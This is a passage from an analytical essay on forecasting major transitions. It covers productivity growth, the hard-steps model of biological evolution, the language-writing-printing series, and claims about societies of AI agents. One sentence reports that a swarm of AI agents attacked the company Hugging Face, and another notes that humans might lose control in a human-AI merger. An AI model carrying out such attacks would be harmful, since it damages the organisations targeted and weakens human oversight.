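Recent productivity growth may not even be exponential. Jones and colleagues compared additive growth, in which productivity rises by a steady amount each year, with growth by a steady percentage, and found that growth was additive.

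If an index of American productivity starts at 1 in 1947 and gains 0.025 every year, it grows by 2.5% at first, by 1.25% in 1987, when it has reached 2, and by 1% in 2007, which is close to the actual rate. Jones and colleagues fitted this additive growth, and exponential growth at a constant percentage rate, to data from 1947 to 1983 and projected both to 2019. The exponential projection was far too high, while the additive one stayed close to the actual figures. They then repeated the comparison with data from 1890 onwards, updating the weight on each model year by year. By 2022 almost all the weight was on additive growth, even when they began with a strong preference for the exponential. Additive growth also did better in most of 23 countries, where the exponential's errors in ten-year forecasts were 30% to 60% larger.

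In Roodman's notation, additive growth means an exponent of -1, since doubling productivity halves its growth rate. This doesn't refute his estimate of 0.55, just as it didn't refute Hanson's modes, because total output also depends on the number of workers and machines. Output could even have accelerated while productivity grew additively under the conditions Kremer describes, where each improvement increased the population and thus the number of inventors.

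Roodman makes a similar argument about ideas getting harder to find. In his illustrative model, the economy tends to explode or collapse as long as the exponent for research difficulty stays above -9. United States data from 1930 to 2015 suggest an exponent of about -3, meaning that after each doubling of technology, the same investment yields an eighth as much new technology. Acceleration can continue despite this decline only if population, like every other input except natural resources, keeps responding to output, and population has not done so since birth rates fell.

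The additive description also has a break in the American data, where the yearly gain roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950. Neither description could have predicted that. Jones and colleagues link the change to the large-scale use of several new technologies, and note that yearly gains also increase during industrial revolutions. Steady gains with an occasional jump look more like Garfinkel's separate transitions than Roodman's continuous acceleration. The jumps also make the additive finding less useful for forecasting, because ninety years of constant gains don't show when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

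### What is left of the forecast

The forecast of 2047 depends on a scale effect that has operated throughout history and still operates now. The ancient data are too poor to establish that it operated in the distant past. The recent data are good, and they are evidence against it operating now, since growth has been below the curve for about forty years. Better estimates of ancient population could settle whether farming societies grew faster as they became larger, but the recent data would still count against the 2047 forecast.

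Garfinkel's objections weaken Roodman's curve more than they weaken Kremer's mechanism. The mechanism plausibly explains why growth could accelerate when more output leads to more inventors, and falling birth rates explain why the acceleration might have stopped. Neither Roodman's 35 data points nor Garfinkel's objections to them can show whether machines could take the inventors' place, which depends on technology.

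## What the spacing of biological transitions can show

Economic history contains only two or three transitions, and most of its early figures are guesses. Biological history contains more, from the first cells to language, and geologists can date many of them from rocks and fossils. But forecasters can't use the average gap between transitions to predict the next one if those transitions had to happen before anyone could exist to count them. Such transitions would have much the same dates whether they were fairly likely or almost impossible.

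### One planet, studied by its own inhabitants

Observer selection is the bias that arises because observers can only look back on a history that produced them. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explained this kind of bias with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. If a trap too small for rats catches a mouse, the catch isn't evidence against rats, because the trap could only have caught a mouse. Similarly, people were bound to find life on the first planet they examined, because they live on it, so finding it there doesn't show whether life is common.

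The speed of a transition can mislead in the same way. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes a 2002 argument that life probably starts easily elsewhere because it started quickly on Earth. It compares this reasoning to giving crows a set of puzzles of unknown difficulty. The experimenter would normally see the crows that failed as well. If she saw only the crows that had solved every puzzle before dark, even a nearly impossible puzzle would seem to take less than a day.

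Carter started from a coincidence between two timescales. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun should burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. The first depends on genetics and the second on the physics of stars, so there is no obvious reason for them to be so close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared when the Sun was young. It would be a strange accident if the average time happened to match the Sun's lifetime. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On most planets it never evolves, and on the few where it does, it must do so before the star burns out.

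### Why the gaps come out equal

Carter modelled this as a series of *n* improbable steps, now usually called hard steps. Each has a small, constant chance of happening per year, and its expected wait is longer than the planet stays habitable. Let T be the habitable time and β the expected wait for one step once the previous step is complete. The probability density for a wait of length *t* is

(1/β) e^(−t/β)

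When β is much longer than T, the exponential stays close to 1 for every *t* up to T. A hard step is therefore about equally likely in any of the available years. For *n* steps in a row, the density of any particular set of waits is approximately

1 / (β₁β₂…βₙ)

as long as the waits add up to less than T. Adding this up over all the sets of waits that fit gives the chance that every step happens in time:

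P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! β₁β₂…βₙ)

Observers exist only where every step succeeded, so the distribution they see is the first expression divided by the second. The expected waits cancel and leave n!/Tⁿ, which depends only on the number of steps and the time available. The dates of the steps are therefore distributed like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length T. Those points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, including the time left after the last step, and each piece averages T/(n + 1) in length.

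The table applies this to a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years and needs four steps. The last column gives the average over the rare planets where all four steps happen in time.

| Step | Expected wait without a deadline (billion years) | Average wait where all four succeed (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.94 |
| Second | 50 | 1.00 |
| Third | 200 | 1.02 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 1.02 |
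| Time left over | | 1.02 |

The fourth step is a hundred times harder than the first, but when all four steps succeed, both take about a billion years. That happens on roughly one such planet in 4 million. If every expected wait were ten times longer, all four would succeed on about one in 40 billion, but the steps would still be about a billion years apart, so nobody could use the dates to tell which case they were in.

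Easy steps, unlike hard ones, take close to their usual time even when the whole sequence has to finish before a deadline. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, imagines a burglar with one hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the two easiest take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, and the third takes 0.20. The last two take 0.24 hours each, so their times don't show that one is normally ten times as hard as the other.

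Individual gaps can still be far from the average. In the four-step example, the standard deviation of a gap is about 0.8 billion years, and about 15% of gaps are shorter than 200 million years. Life's early appearance is therefore weak evidence that life starts easily, as *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) argued. If four hard steps had to fit into 5.2 billion years, the first would happen within 400 million years about 27% of the time.

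Cancer data offer a check on the mathematics. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that human cancers typically require six or seven hard mutations, and that the timing of cancer follows the Tⁿ power law. Doctors can also work out the rate of cancer because they can count the people who never develop it, but nobody has a comparable count of planets where life failed to start or never became intelligent.

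### The dates say more about how many steps there were

The time left over should also average T/(n + 1), so it can be used to estimate *n*. Carter thought the Sun was about halfway through its useful life, which suggested one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the fossil record had led him to expect many. He guessed that features such as the placenta were either easier to evolve than they looked or unnecessary for civilization.

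Carter also considered the possibility that Earth would become uninhabitable much sooner, but regarded it as ad hoc. Later climate research supported it, finding that the brightening Sun will probably end complex life in about a billion years. Humans therefore arrived after roughly four-fifths of the habitable period. Carter revised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), and Watson (2008) gave a best guess of four steps. These estimates rest largely on a single gap, between now and the end of complex life, and its length is only a forecast.

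### How rare the transitions might be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues fixed the number of transitions and estimated the expected wait for each, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and estimating how many there were. They used the origin of life (3.8 billion years ago in their main calculation), cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), and human intelligence with language, which they dated to roughly the present. The habitable period began 4.2 billion years ago and ends a billion years from now.

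Their Bayesian method started with a range of possible waits and used the dates to update the probability of each. They gave the same initial probability to every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁰ billion years. To correct for observer selection, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

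| Transitions included | Probability that intelligence had a better than 1% chance of evolving, before using the dates | The same, after using the dates | Probability that the chance was better than one in a trillion, after using the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, nucleated cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The dates almost certainly rule out very short expected waits, such as a few million years for a transition that took a billion. As the expected waits get longer, the corrected probability of the observed dates levels off instead of falling to zero. After the update, the possible expected waits for a billion-year transition range from several hundred million years to 10¹⁰ billion years. On a logarithmic scale, nearly all of that range is longer than Earth's lifetime.

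The conclusion that intelligence is extremely rare therefore depends heavily on the upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the dates fit long and extremely long waits equally well, so only the starting assumptions can distinguish between them. They calculated that, with three transitions, the limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of arising.

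They consider such a limit unreasonable because a transition might require a rare combination of many parts. For example, a protein chain of 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, far too many to search at random. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution selected ones that fold easily, but no such selection could have happened before life began. This chemical argument is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but the spacing of the transitions doesn't strengthen it.

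A second, independent origin of a transition would be much stronger evidence, because an event with an expected wait of a trillion years would almost never happen twice on one planet. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it can't have been extremely improbable. An earlier date usually helps much less. If nucleated cells were found from 3 billion years ago, the expected wait for them could still be more than a trillion years. But evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would show that life starts fairly easily.

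The result also depends on how observers should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a theory becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. This favours universes full of intelligent life and would rule out the slowest rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the assumption for their main analysis because it would also make an enormous or infinite universe nearly certain without astronomical evidence.

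They predict that the planets of small red stars are very poor places for complex life, if humans are typical observers. Testing this doesn't require more fossils. Small red stars last about a trillion years, so life on their planets would have far more time to complete the steps. If those planets were as suitable as Earth, intelligence would be 10,000 to 10 billion times more likely to arise there than in a window as short as Earth's, depending on the number of steps. Typical observers would then live around red stars, but humans orbit a much shorter-lived star.

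### Steps that waited for oxygen

Carter rejected fast evolution partly because he could think of no reason why humans should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reply in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Earth scientists can easily think of reasons. They argue that there may have been no hard steps, and that each transition may have happened reasonably soon after the environment allowed it.

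Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it stabilized near today's level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of the present level, so Earth has been suitable for them for only the last 9% of its history. Open fires need about 88%. Nucleated cells needed much less, at most 0.4%, but even that was probably unavailable for the first half of Earth's history.

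Supporters of hard steps point out that several important transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first success may have prevented later ones by filling the available niche or changing the environment. Early life, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Alternatively, a transition may have happened several times, but all except one of the resulting lineages died out. The plastids in plant cells descend from bacteria that another cell absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* independently acquired similar structures about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably never have learned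 of them.

Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the spacing appears to support Carter's model. Their five candidates for hard steps are life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, nucleated cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. But this support is weaker than it looks, because Hanson and Watson had made roughly even spacing one of the criteria for a hard step, and spacing can't confirm the model if it helped select the candidates.

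The oxygen account also leaves much of the timing unexplained. There was enough oxygen for nucleated cells by about 2.2 billion years ago, but their oldest clear fossils are about 1.65 billion years old. Humans appeared some 400 million years after the air became suitable for them. These delays may be due to other conditions, such as nutrients or temperature, or to chance. Oxygen can't explain the timing of photosynthesis, since photosynthesis produced the oxygen. If photosynthesis was itself a hard step, the timing of the later transitions depended on an unlikely event.

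Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations by arguing that a few unlikely biological events each set off environmental changes that took hundreds of millions of years. These delays leave less time for random waiting, so they imply fewer hard steps. For example, 1.5 billion years of delay in a habitable period of 5.5 billion leaves 4 billion for the steps and the habitable time after the last one. If that remaining time is a billion years, the implied number of steps is three instead of four or five. Watson estimates two or three.

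Mills and colleagues, who do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, propose looking for lost origins of the candidate transitions and working out more exactly what conditions each one needed. Telescopes may provide a more direct test. If there were no hard steps, many Earth-like planets of sufficient age should have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson thinks astronomers may find planets with air like the early Earth's, but probably none with air like today's. A survey of Earth-like planets would include those where a transition never happened, so it could measure how often the transition happens, which another fossil date could not.

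### Why writing and printing are different

Observer selection hides the rate of a step only if observers could not exist without it. Life and nucleated cells are clearly such steps. Language may be one too, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include it in their final transition. Writing, printing and industry are not, because people lived without them for most of human history and were still observers.

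Carter complicates this by making a scientific civilization the end point of his model. Only people with science could date rocks and estimate the lifetime of the Sun, and science as we know it depends on writing. Even under this narrower definition of an observer, writing was almost certainly not a hard step. It appeared about 5,000 years ago, within roughly 200,000 years of the first *Homo sapiens*, whereas hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. If five hard steps had to fit into 5 billion years, the chance of a particular gap being 200,000 years or less would be about one in 5,000. Writing is more like one of Hanson's easy locks, which take about as long to open with a deadline as without one.

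The dates of human transitions can therefore be evidence of how quickly such changes happen, although there are few of them and they all come from one species. The dates of hard biological steps can't be used to enlarge the sample. Modis and Panov put both kinds of event on a single curve, but if an early event was a hard step, the gap before it depends on the number of steps and the time available, not on how likely the step was. The next transition also wasn't needed for present observers to exist, so the average gap between biological transitions can't be used to predict when it will happen.

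## Language, writing and printing as a sequence with a next member

Several writers have treated language, writing and printing as a series and added a next member, usually a technology of their own time. Three events are too few to fit a curve, so these writers looked for a property the events share and asked what else has it. Each forecast depends mainly on which property the writer chose.

### Robertson counts information

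In a 1990 article, "The Information Revolution", the American scientist Douglas Robertson ranked civilizations by how much information they could handle. A post on the blog New Savanna describes this as a four-stage theory. In *The New Renaissance*, Robertson (1998) argued that language, writing and printing each changed how people produce, store and distribute information, and that each set off an information explosion. He considered the computer the most important invention in the history of technology, and its information explosion the largest yet. The table gives the levels as Munafo lists them in *Stages of Civilization*, without a unit, but the relative increases are the same in any unit.

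| Level | Amount of data | Increase over the level before |
|---|---|---|
| Before language | 10⁷ | |
| Language | 10⁹ | 100-fold |
| Writing | 10¹¹ | 100-fold |
| Printing | 10¹⁷ | 1 million-fold |
| Computers | 10²⁵ | 100 million-fold |

These numbers don't show where one level ends and the next begins. If a hundredfold increase is enough for a new level, as it was for language and writing, then printing's increase amounts to three levels and the computer's to four. If a new level requires a millionfold increase, language and writing don't count.

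The computer was already 45 years old in 1990, so Robertson was forecasting how much it would matter, not whether or when it would come. He expected it to bring a new level of civilization. Stored data has grown enormously since then, which fits his forecast as far as quantity goes, but quantity is a poor guide to importance. An hour of high-definition video takes as much storage as the text of a few thousand books, and a society that recorded more video would rank higher on Robertson's scale without being able to do anything new.

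### Harnad looks for changes in thinking

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist then at Princeton, used a stricter rule in *Post-Gutenberg Galaxy* (Harnad, 1991), counting a new medium as a revolution only if it had a qualitative effect on how people think. Speech let people state propositions. Writing preserved those propositions without the speaker, and printing removed the need to copy them by hand. The telephone, typewriter and photocopier did not qualify because they only improved on what speech, writing and print had started. Harnad admitted that a purist could say the same of printing.

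He expected the fourth revolution to come from electronic networks, through what he called "scholarly skywriting". A scholar would post an idea to a discussion group, and every member would see it within minutes and could reply. He argued that people speak at a pace the brain evolved to handle, while writing is slower and loses the quick back-and-forth of conversation. At a print journal in 1991, peer review took three weeks to three months and publication another three to nine months. Other researchers usually took several years to respond, by which time the author was probably thinking about something else. He thought networks could bring scholarly exchange close to the speed of speech while keeping the permanence and peer review of print.

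Harnad drew largely on his own experience. An online discussion of artificial intelligence, mostly with students and programmers, had led him to formulate a problem that he and others then studied for years. He had also helped turn an electronic newsletter into a refereed online journal, PSYCOLOQUY, which aimed to review some contributions within hours. He called the revolution "a foregone conclusion" and expected a "lightning-fast phase transition" once scholars had tried the new medium.

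About half of this came true. Scholarship moved from paper to networks, and many researchers now post papers online before a journal has accepted them. The change wasn't lightning-fast, though. Four years later, in THES's *PostGutenberg Galaxy* (1995), Harnad was still explaining why scholars would want to publish on the network for free. Refereed discussion at the speed of conversation, the most distinctive part of his forecast, never became the normal way to publish, and peer review still usually takes months. Fast written exchange flourished mainly outside scholarship and without referees. Harnad had complained that people used the networks of his day as "a global graffiti board" and hoped that would change.

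Nobody can score his larger claim, that networks would change how people think, because he offered no way to measure such a change. He also attributed the qualitative effects of earlier media to speed and scale, but didn't say how large a gain in either produces a qualitative change.

Networks don't continue his pattern either. Writing made a text independent of its speaker, and printing made it independent of the copyist, but networks mainly restore the speed that writing had lost. Someone who continued the pattern might have predicted text independent of a human writer. That would have described language models better than e-mail, though the continuation is much easier to see now than it was in 1991.

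### Kelly looks for new levels of organization

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, modelled his list in The Technium's *Major Transitions in Technology* on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's. He includes a change only if it organizes information at a level that did not exist before. This excludes iron, steam power and electricity and leaves six transitions: language, writing with mathematical notation, printing, science, industrial production and universal communication. He counts science because it extracts reliable facts from a mass of information, tests them and links them, and industrial production because manufacturers used this knowledge to reorganize matter, with interchangeable parts and assembly lines.

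Kelly describes the sixth transition as happening now. Manufacturers are adding tiny chips to their products, and he expects that even the smallest disposable item will eventually do a little computing and communicating. He calls the resulting web the greatest ordering of information so far but not the final one.

Kelly's forecast is partly right. Many cars, appliances and travel tickets now contain chips that communicate, but most packaging and other throwaway goods don't. Because the forecast has no deadline, it could still prove completely right. His claim that such chips form a new level is harder to check. He treats indexes and library catalogues as products of writing and printing but scholarly journals as part of science, and he gives no test for telling the two cases apart.

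Robertson, Harnad and Kelly agree on the first three members, but the fourth is the computer for Robertson, the network for Harnad and science for Kelly. The latest member on each list is a technology that was spreading when its author wrote. Derricourt (2025), in *What innovations changed the human world for ever?*, warns against this habit, which he calls "presentism", the sense that our own society stands at the top of a historical trajectory. His five innovations are fire, the domestication of the horse, writing, printing and radio.

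Murray notes in *Changing Technologies, Changing Literacies Communities?* that new technologies of reading and writing have repeatedly attracted fervent promotion and a belief that they were inevitable. She finds that historical data don't support the premise that the technology itself causes a revolution. Harnad's "foregone conclusion" expresses the same belief in inevitability. His confidence isn't evidence for his forecast, although the part about moving online did come true.

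### What the gaps would predict

Nobody named here calculated a date from the spacing of the events. The arithmetic below illustrates what happens if someone tries.

Suppose language began 100,000 years before the year 2000. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) dates writing to about 3200 BCE and the printing press to the 1450s. If we use 1450 for printing and 1945 for the computer, the gaps between transitions are 94,800, 4,650 and 495 years. The last gap is 10.6% as long as the one before. If that ratio holds, the next transition comes 53 years after the computer, in about 1998.

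The web was spreading in 1998, so a defender of the method could say its prediction was correct. But the same ratio puts the following transition less than six years later, and infinitely many more before the end of 2004.

The next table repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices. Each row uses only the last two gaps.

| Events used | Last two gaps (years) | Next transition |
|---|---|---|
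| Writing, printing (1450), computer (1945) | 4,650 and 495 | 1998 |
| The same, with networks (1990) instead of the computer | 4,650 and 540 | 2053 |
| The same, with ChatGPT (2022) instead of the computer | 4,650 and 572 | 2092 |
| Writing, East Asian printing (about 700), computer | 3,900 and 1,245 | 2342 |
| Language (50,000 years ago), writing, computer | 44,800 and 5,145 | 2536 |
| Language (100,000 years ago), writing, computer | 94,800 and 5,145 | 2224 |
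| Language (200,000 years ago), writing, computer | 194,800 and 5,145 | 2081 |
| Language (300,000 years ago), writing, computer | 294,800 and 5,145 | 2035 |

Leaving out printing, as Harnad's purist would, moves the forecast from 1998 to 2224. Keeping printing but dating it from East Asia, where Derricourt says it began, moves the forecast even further. Without printing, the result depends heavily on the date of language, which researchers disagree about by hundreds of thousands of years. Harnad placed language hundreds of thousands of years ago and writing, very loosely, tens of thousands. If writing were 20,000 years old, the first row would give 1958.

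With printing on the list, the date of language affects the forecast only if the forecaster averages the ratios. The geometric mean of the two ratios gives 1997 if language is 50,000 years old, 1981 if it is 100,000 and 1970 if it is 200,000. Averaging also hides the possibility that the ratio is not constant, which is a more basic problem. Whether the series has a regular pattern depends on the date of language, the least certain in the series. The two ratios are almost identical, at 10.4% and 10.6%, if language is 50,000 years old, but the second is more than four times the first if language is 200,000 years old.

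Longer lists of transitions don't show a steady acceleration. Kelly gives no dates, but if science starts with the first scientific journals in 1665, industry in about 1780 and networked objects in about 2000, the gaps after printing are about 215, 115 and 220 years. On Derricourt's list, the longest gap by far is between fire and the domestication of the horse. Writing came less than a thousand years after the horse, printing in Europe more than 4,000 years after writing, and radio about 450 years after printing, so the gaps shrink, lengthen and shrink again.

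### A society of people and AI agents

The same series might show what form the next transition will take, even if it can't show when it will happen. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), published in *Science*, makes this argument. All three authors belong to a Google research team, and Evans is also at the University of Chicago. They use "intelligence explosion" for past jumps in collective intelligence as well as for the coming one, a broader meaning than AI rapidly improving AI.

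They claim that each earlier explosion created "a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition" rather than upgrading individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations, so no individual had to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so in this sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

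Evans and colleagues place AI next in this series because language models learn from the accumulated record of people communicating. If the pattern continues, the next explosion will be a society in which billions of people work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem might copy itself, assign parts of the problem to the copies and combine the results. They expect intelligence to grow like a city and consider the idea of one enormous machine mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

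They also have evidence from a study that two of them worked on, which looked at current reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did better on hard problems by producing something like a debate, in which different perspectives are questioned and checked against each other. Accuracy rose when the researchers strengthened this conversational style. Nobody had trained the models to debate. In related work, rewarding a model only for correct answers made the behaviour more frequent.

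This is good evidence that debate helps these models reason, but weaker evidence that intelligence has to be social. The models learned from text written by people, who often argue with each other, so debate may be the most useful method in that text. Evans and colleagues give this explanation themselves when they describe the models as a residue of human communication.

### Is the pattern in the events or in the description?

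Of the cases that Evans and colleagues cite, writing fits their rule best. As far as anyone knows, it spread without any change in the brain, and Harnad thought so too. But he thought language had left permanent changes in our neural hardware. Injuries to particular areas on the left side of the brain specifically damage speaking and understanding, and he took this as a sign of those changes. The primate case fits the rule even less well. Evans and colleagues base it on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, according to which life in larger groups favoured larger brains, and larger brains are an upgrade to individual hardware.

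Others have described the same history without focusing on society. Donald's three transitions gave individual minds new ways to represent the world, although the last also relied on storage outside the head. Barron and colleagues list five transitions, all of them changes in how a nervous system is organized. A forecaster using their list would expect the next transition to be a new architecture, which could easily belong to a single machine. The social pattern therefore depends partly on which events Evans and colleagues chose and which aspect of each they described.

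Even if every jump since language was social, that pattern may have held because nobody could enlarge, copy or redesign a human brain. The only quick way to increase what people could do was to connect more of them or store more of their knowledge. AI models don't have this limit, because engineers can enlarge them, copy them and train better ones.

Earlier patterns have also broken. The first seven transitions on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list all depended on molecules that parents passed to their offspring. The eighth was language, which children learn, so someone extrapolating from the first seven would have wrongly expected it to depend on inherited molecules too.

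Evans and colleagues have a much shorter run, with only three cases. Laplace's rule of succession uses only the number of cases to estimate the chance that a run will continue. For three out of three, it gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones in every relevant way. Even on that generous assumption, a one-in-five chance of an exception is too high to justify "almost certainly wrong".

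The forecast is also hard to prove false. Evans and colleagues count the debate inside one reasoning model as a society, so a single dominant model with such internal debate would confirm their forecast, even though it is very close to the single machine mind they reject. The forecast becomes testable if "society" means separate agents with different roles and researchers compare many agents with one better model at the same total cost.

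The evidence so far is mixed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviewed experiments with agents working in parallel. More agents solved more problems in the same time, but the gains on harder problems often shrank very quickly and sometimes may have stopped. Naam warns that there are few such experiments. According to the introduction to his essay, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem. That would count in favour of collectives, but the introduction adds that individual models keep improving with or without a swarm.

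Evans and colleagues could reply that a crowd of identical agents isn't much of a society, and that the gains should come from specialization, hierarchy and structured disagreement. They acknowledge that researchers have hardly applied a century of work on human teams to AI, so their proposal is worth testing, but they made their strong claim before the tests. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026) describes the more cautious position of five Google DeepMind researchers. They find it plausible that general intelligence will emerge from a network of specialized agents, partly because such a network could be cheaper than one universal model, but they accept that it could also emerge as a single model.

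Evans and colleagues worry that the single-mind view leads governments to try to prevent a technology that may never exist. They would put as much effort into building institutions for AI agents as into building the agents. These institutions would have defined roles like those of judge and jury, and government AI systems would audit private ones. Many of these measures would be useful whichever view is right. But a government that neglected the risks from one very capable system because of three historical examples would be poorly prepared if such a system were built.

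### Large models as cultural technologies

A year earlier, Evans had co-written *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which puts AI in the same series but draws a different conclusion. It compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and argues that people shouldn't think of them primarily as intelligent agents.

The comparison rests on how these systems compress information. A market price reduces what many buyers and sellers know to one number. Most of the detail is lost, but people can act on the price without understanding the whole economy. A large model does something similar with text and images. It summarizes more writing than anyone could read and lets users rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws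 on thousands of earlier applicants.

Farrell and colleagues distinguish what kind of technology something is from how much it changes. Wikipedia was a new cultural technology, but they suggest that its effects may have been limited. Steam and electricity weren't cultural technologies, but they still changed culture. So even if large models belong in a series with writing and print, that doesn't show they will matter as much. Farrell and colleagues say nobody knows yet whether they will. Robertson and Kelly didn't make this distinction and counted any technology that met the rule as a transition.

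The claim that large models aren't agents has held up less well. Farrell and colleagues compared the models to library catalogues and said that making them larger would not turn them into agents, though different systems might become agents in the future. Developers have since used the same kind of model to build agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The introduction to Naam's essay mentions an attack by a swarm of such agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The comparison with print can still hold, because a system may act on its own and still take most of what it knows from human culture. Evans's 2026 paper combines the two ideas. It cites the 2025 paper for the claim that machines have absorbed human social intelligence, then predicts that most of the minds in the next explosion will not be biological.

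Two of his earlier co-authors, Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, have kept to the original position. Farrell wrote in August 2025 that it "pushes Singularity thinking to one side", as quoted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). In May 2026, he and Shalizi argued in *AI as Social Technology* that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and described AI as "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution". On that view, the series has no next member yet because the last transition hasn't finished.

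### When humans and AI would count as one individual

Biologists can ask a narrower question because they have a criterion for when separate units have become one. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to a merger like the one that produced cells with a nucleus. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, they already see mechanisms for this, such as AI systems that influence whom people choose as partners.

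Influence alone would not be enough for natural selection to act on a human–AI pair as a whole. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the pair would have to reproduce as a pair, differ from other pairs and pass on its traits. He describes three routes by which this could happen.

On the first route, large AI systems persist and improve through retraining but don't reproduce. They could change which people have children, or how many, without becoming part of a new individual. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. On the second route, AI systems reproduce, evolve as their own lineages and form partnerships with people, like two species in symbiosis. On the third, parents pass AI to their children. For example, society might ensure that every child receives a system derived from the ones its parents used. A reliable rule of transmission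 would be enough, so the AI would not need to enter anyone's genes.

Evans and colleagues treat language as the origin of a new social unit. Rainey's criterion leads him to list it instead among the things that reshaped human evolution without changing the unit that natural selection acts on. A society of people and AI agents could be extremely capable and still fail his test, as a modern state does. The two forecasts therefore don't compete directly, since Evans and colleagues' is about what a group can do and Rainey's is about what reproduces.

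Rainey gives no date, but the third route would have to be slow. If parents pass AI to their children, each round of selection takes a human generation of 25 to 30 years, so ten rounds would take about 250 to 300 years. Companies might make the transition sooner. Rainey suggests that a firm could encode its routines, knowledge and training in a portable AI system, and a copy could then recruit people and start a similar firm. Firms already vary and compete, and this would give them something close to offspring. Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna with ideas about how business structures might support this. Schönfeldt says in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how people and replicating AI lineages could come under this kind of selection at all.

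Rainey is more definite about what the parts would lose in a merger. In every major transition he considers, they lost much of their independence. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the subordinate mitochondrion. If people merged with AI, having built it would not guarantee them the controlling role.

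## The printing press as a precedent for computers and AI

Some forecasters compare new technology with printing alone, leaving out language and writing. Graham (2016), in *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, observes that we constantly look for an image of ourselves in the past, and quotes a scholar who thinks the present information revolution may surpass the one printing caused. A single precedent provides no intervals between transitions to extrapolate from, but historians know a great deal about printing, so forecasters can use it to predict what kinds of change will come and how long they will take.

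### Dewar's forecast for networked computers

*The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998) compares printing with networked computers in unusual detail. RAND, an American policy institute, funded its researcher James Dewar to work on the question for four weeks, and he called the result "speculation of the highest order". He argued that printing was the first true one-to-many medium, because it let a small group reach a very large one fairly quickly, and that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium. He saw no change of similar size between the two. He then looked for matching changes in how people handle knowledge.

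| Activity | Before printing | With printing | With networked computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving, updating and spreading knowledge | Manuscripts, each copy slightly different | Identical copies that readers could help correct | Linked texts that many readers can correct at once |
| Finding it | Memory | Indexes, page numbers, catalogues | Full-text search |
| Owning it | Loose attribution | Printers' privileges, patents, copyright | Unknown |
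| Acquiring it | Listening | Reading | Interactive use, with help from other users |

His last parallel concerned unintended consequences. Erasmus wanted to correct the text of the Bible and reform the Church, but his work helped prepare the way for Protestantism. Copernicus wanted to correct an ancient book of astronomy and ended up proposing that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe. Computer networks had already had unintended consequences too. The American government funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, so that researchers could share distant computers, but within two years they were using it mainly for email.

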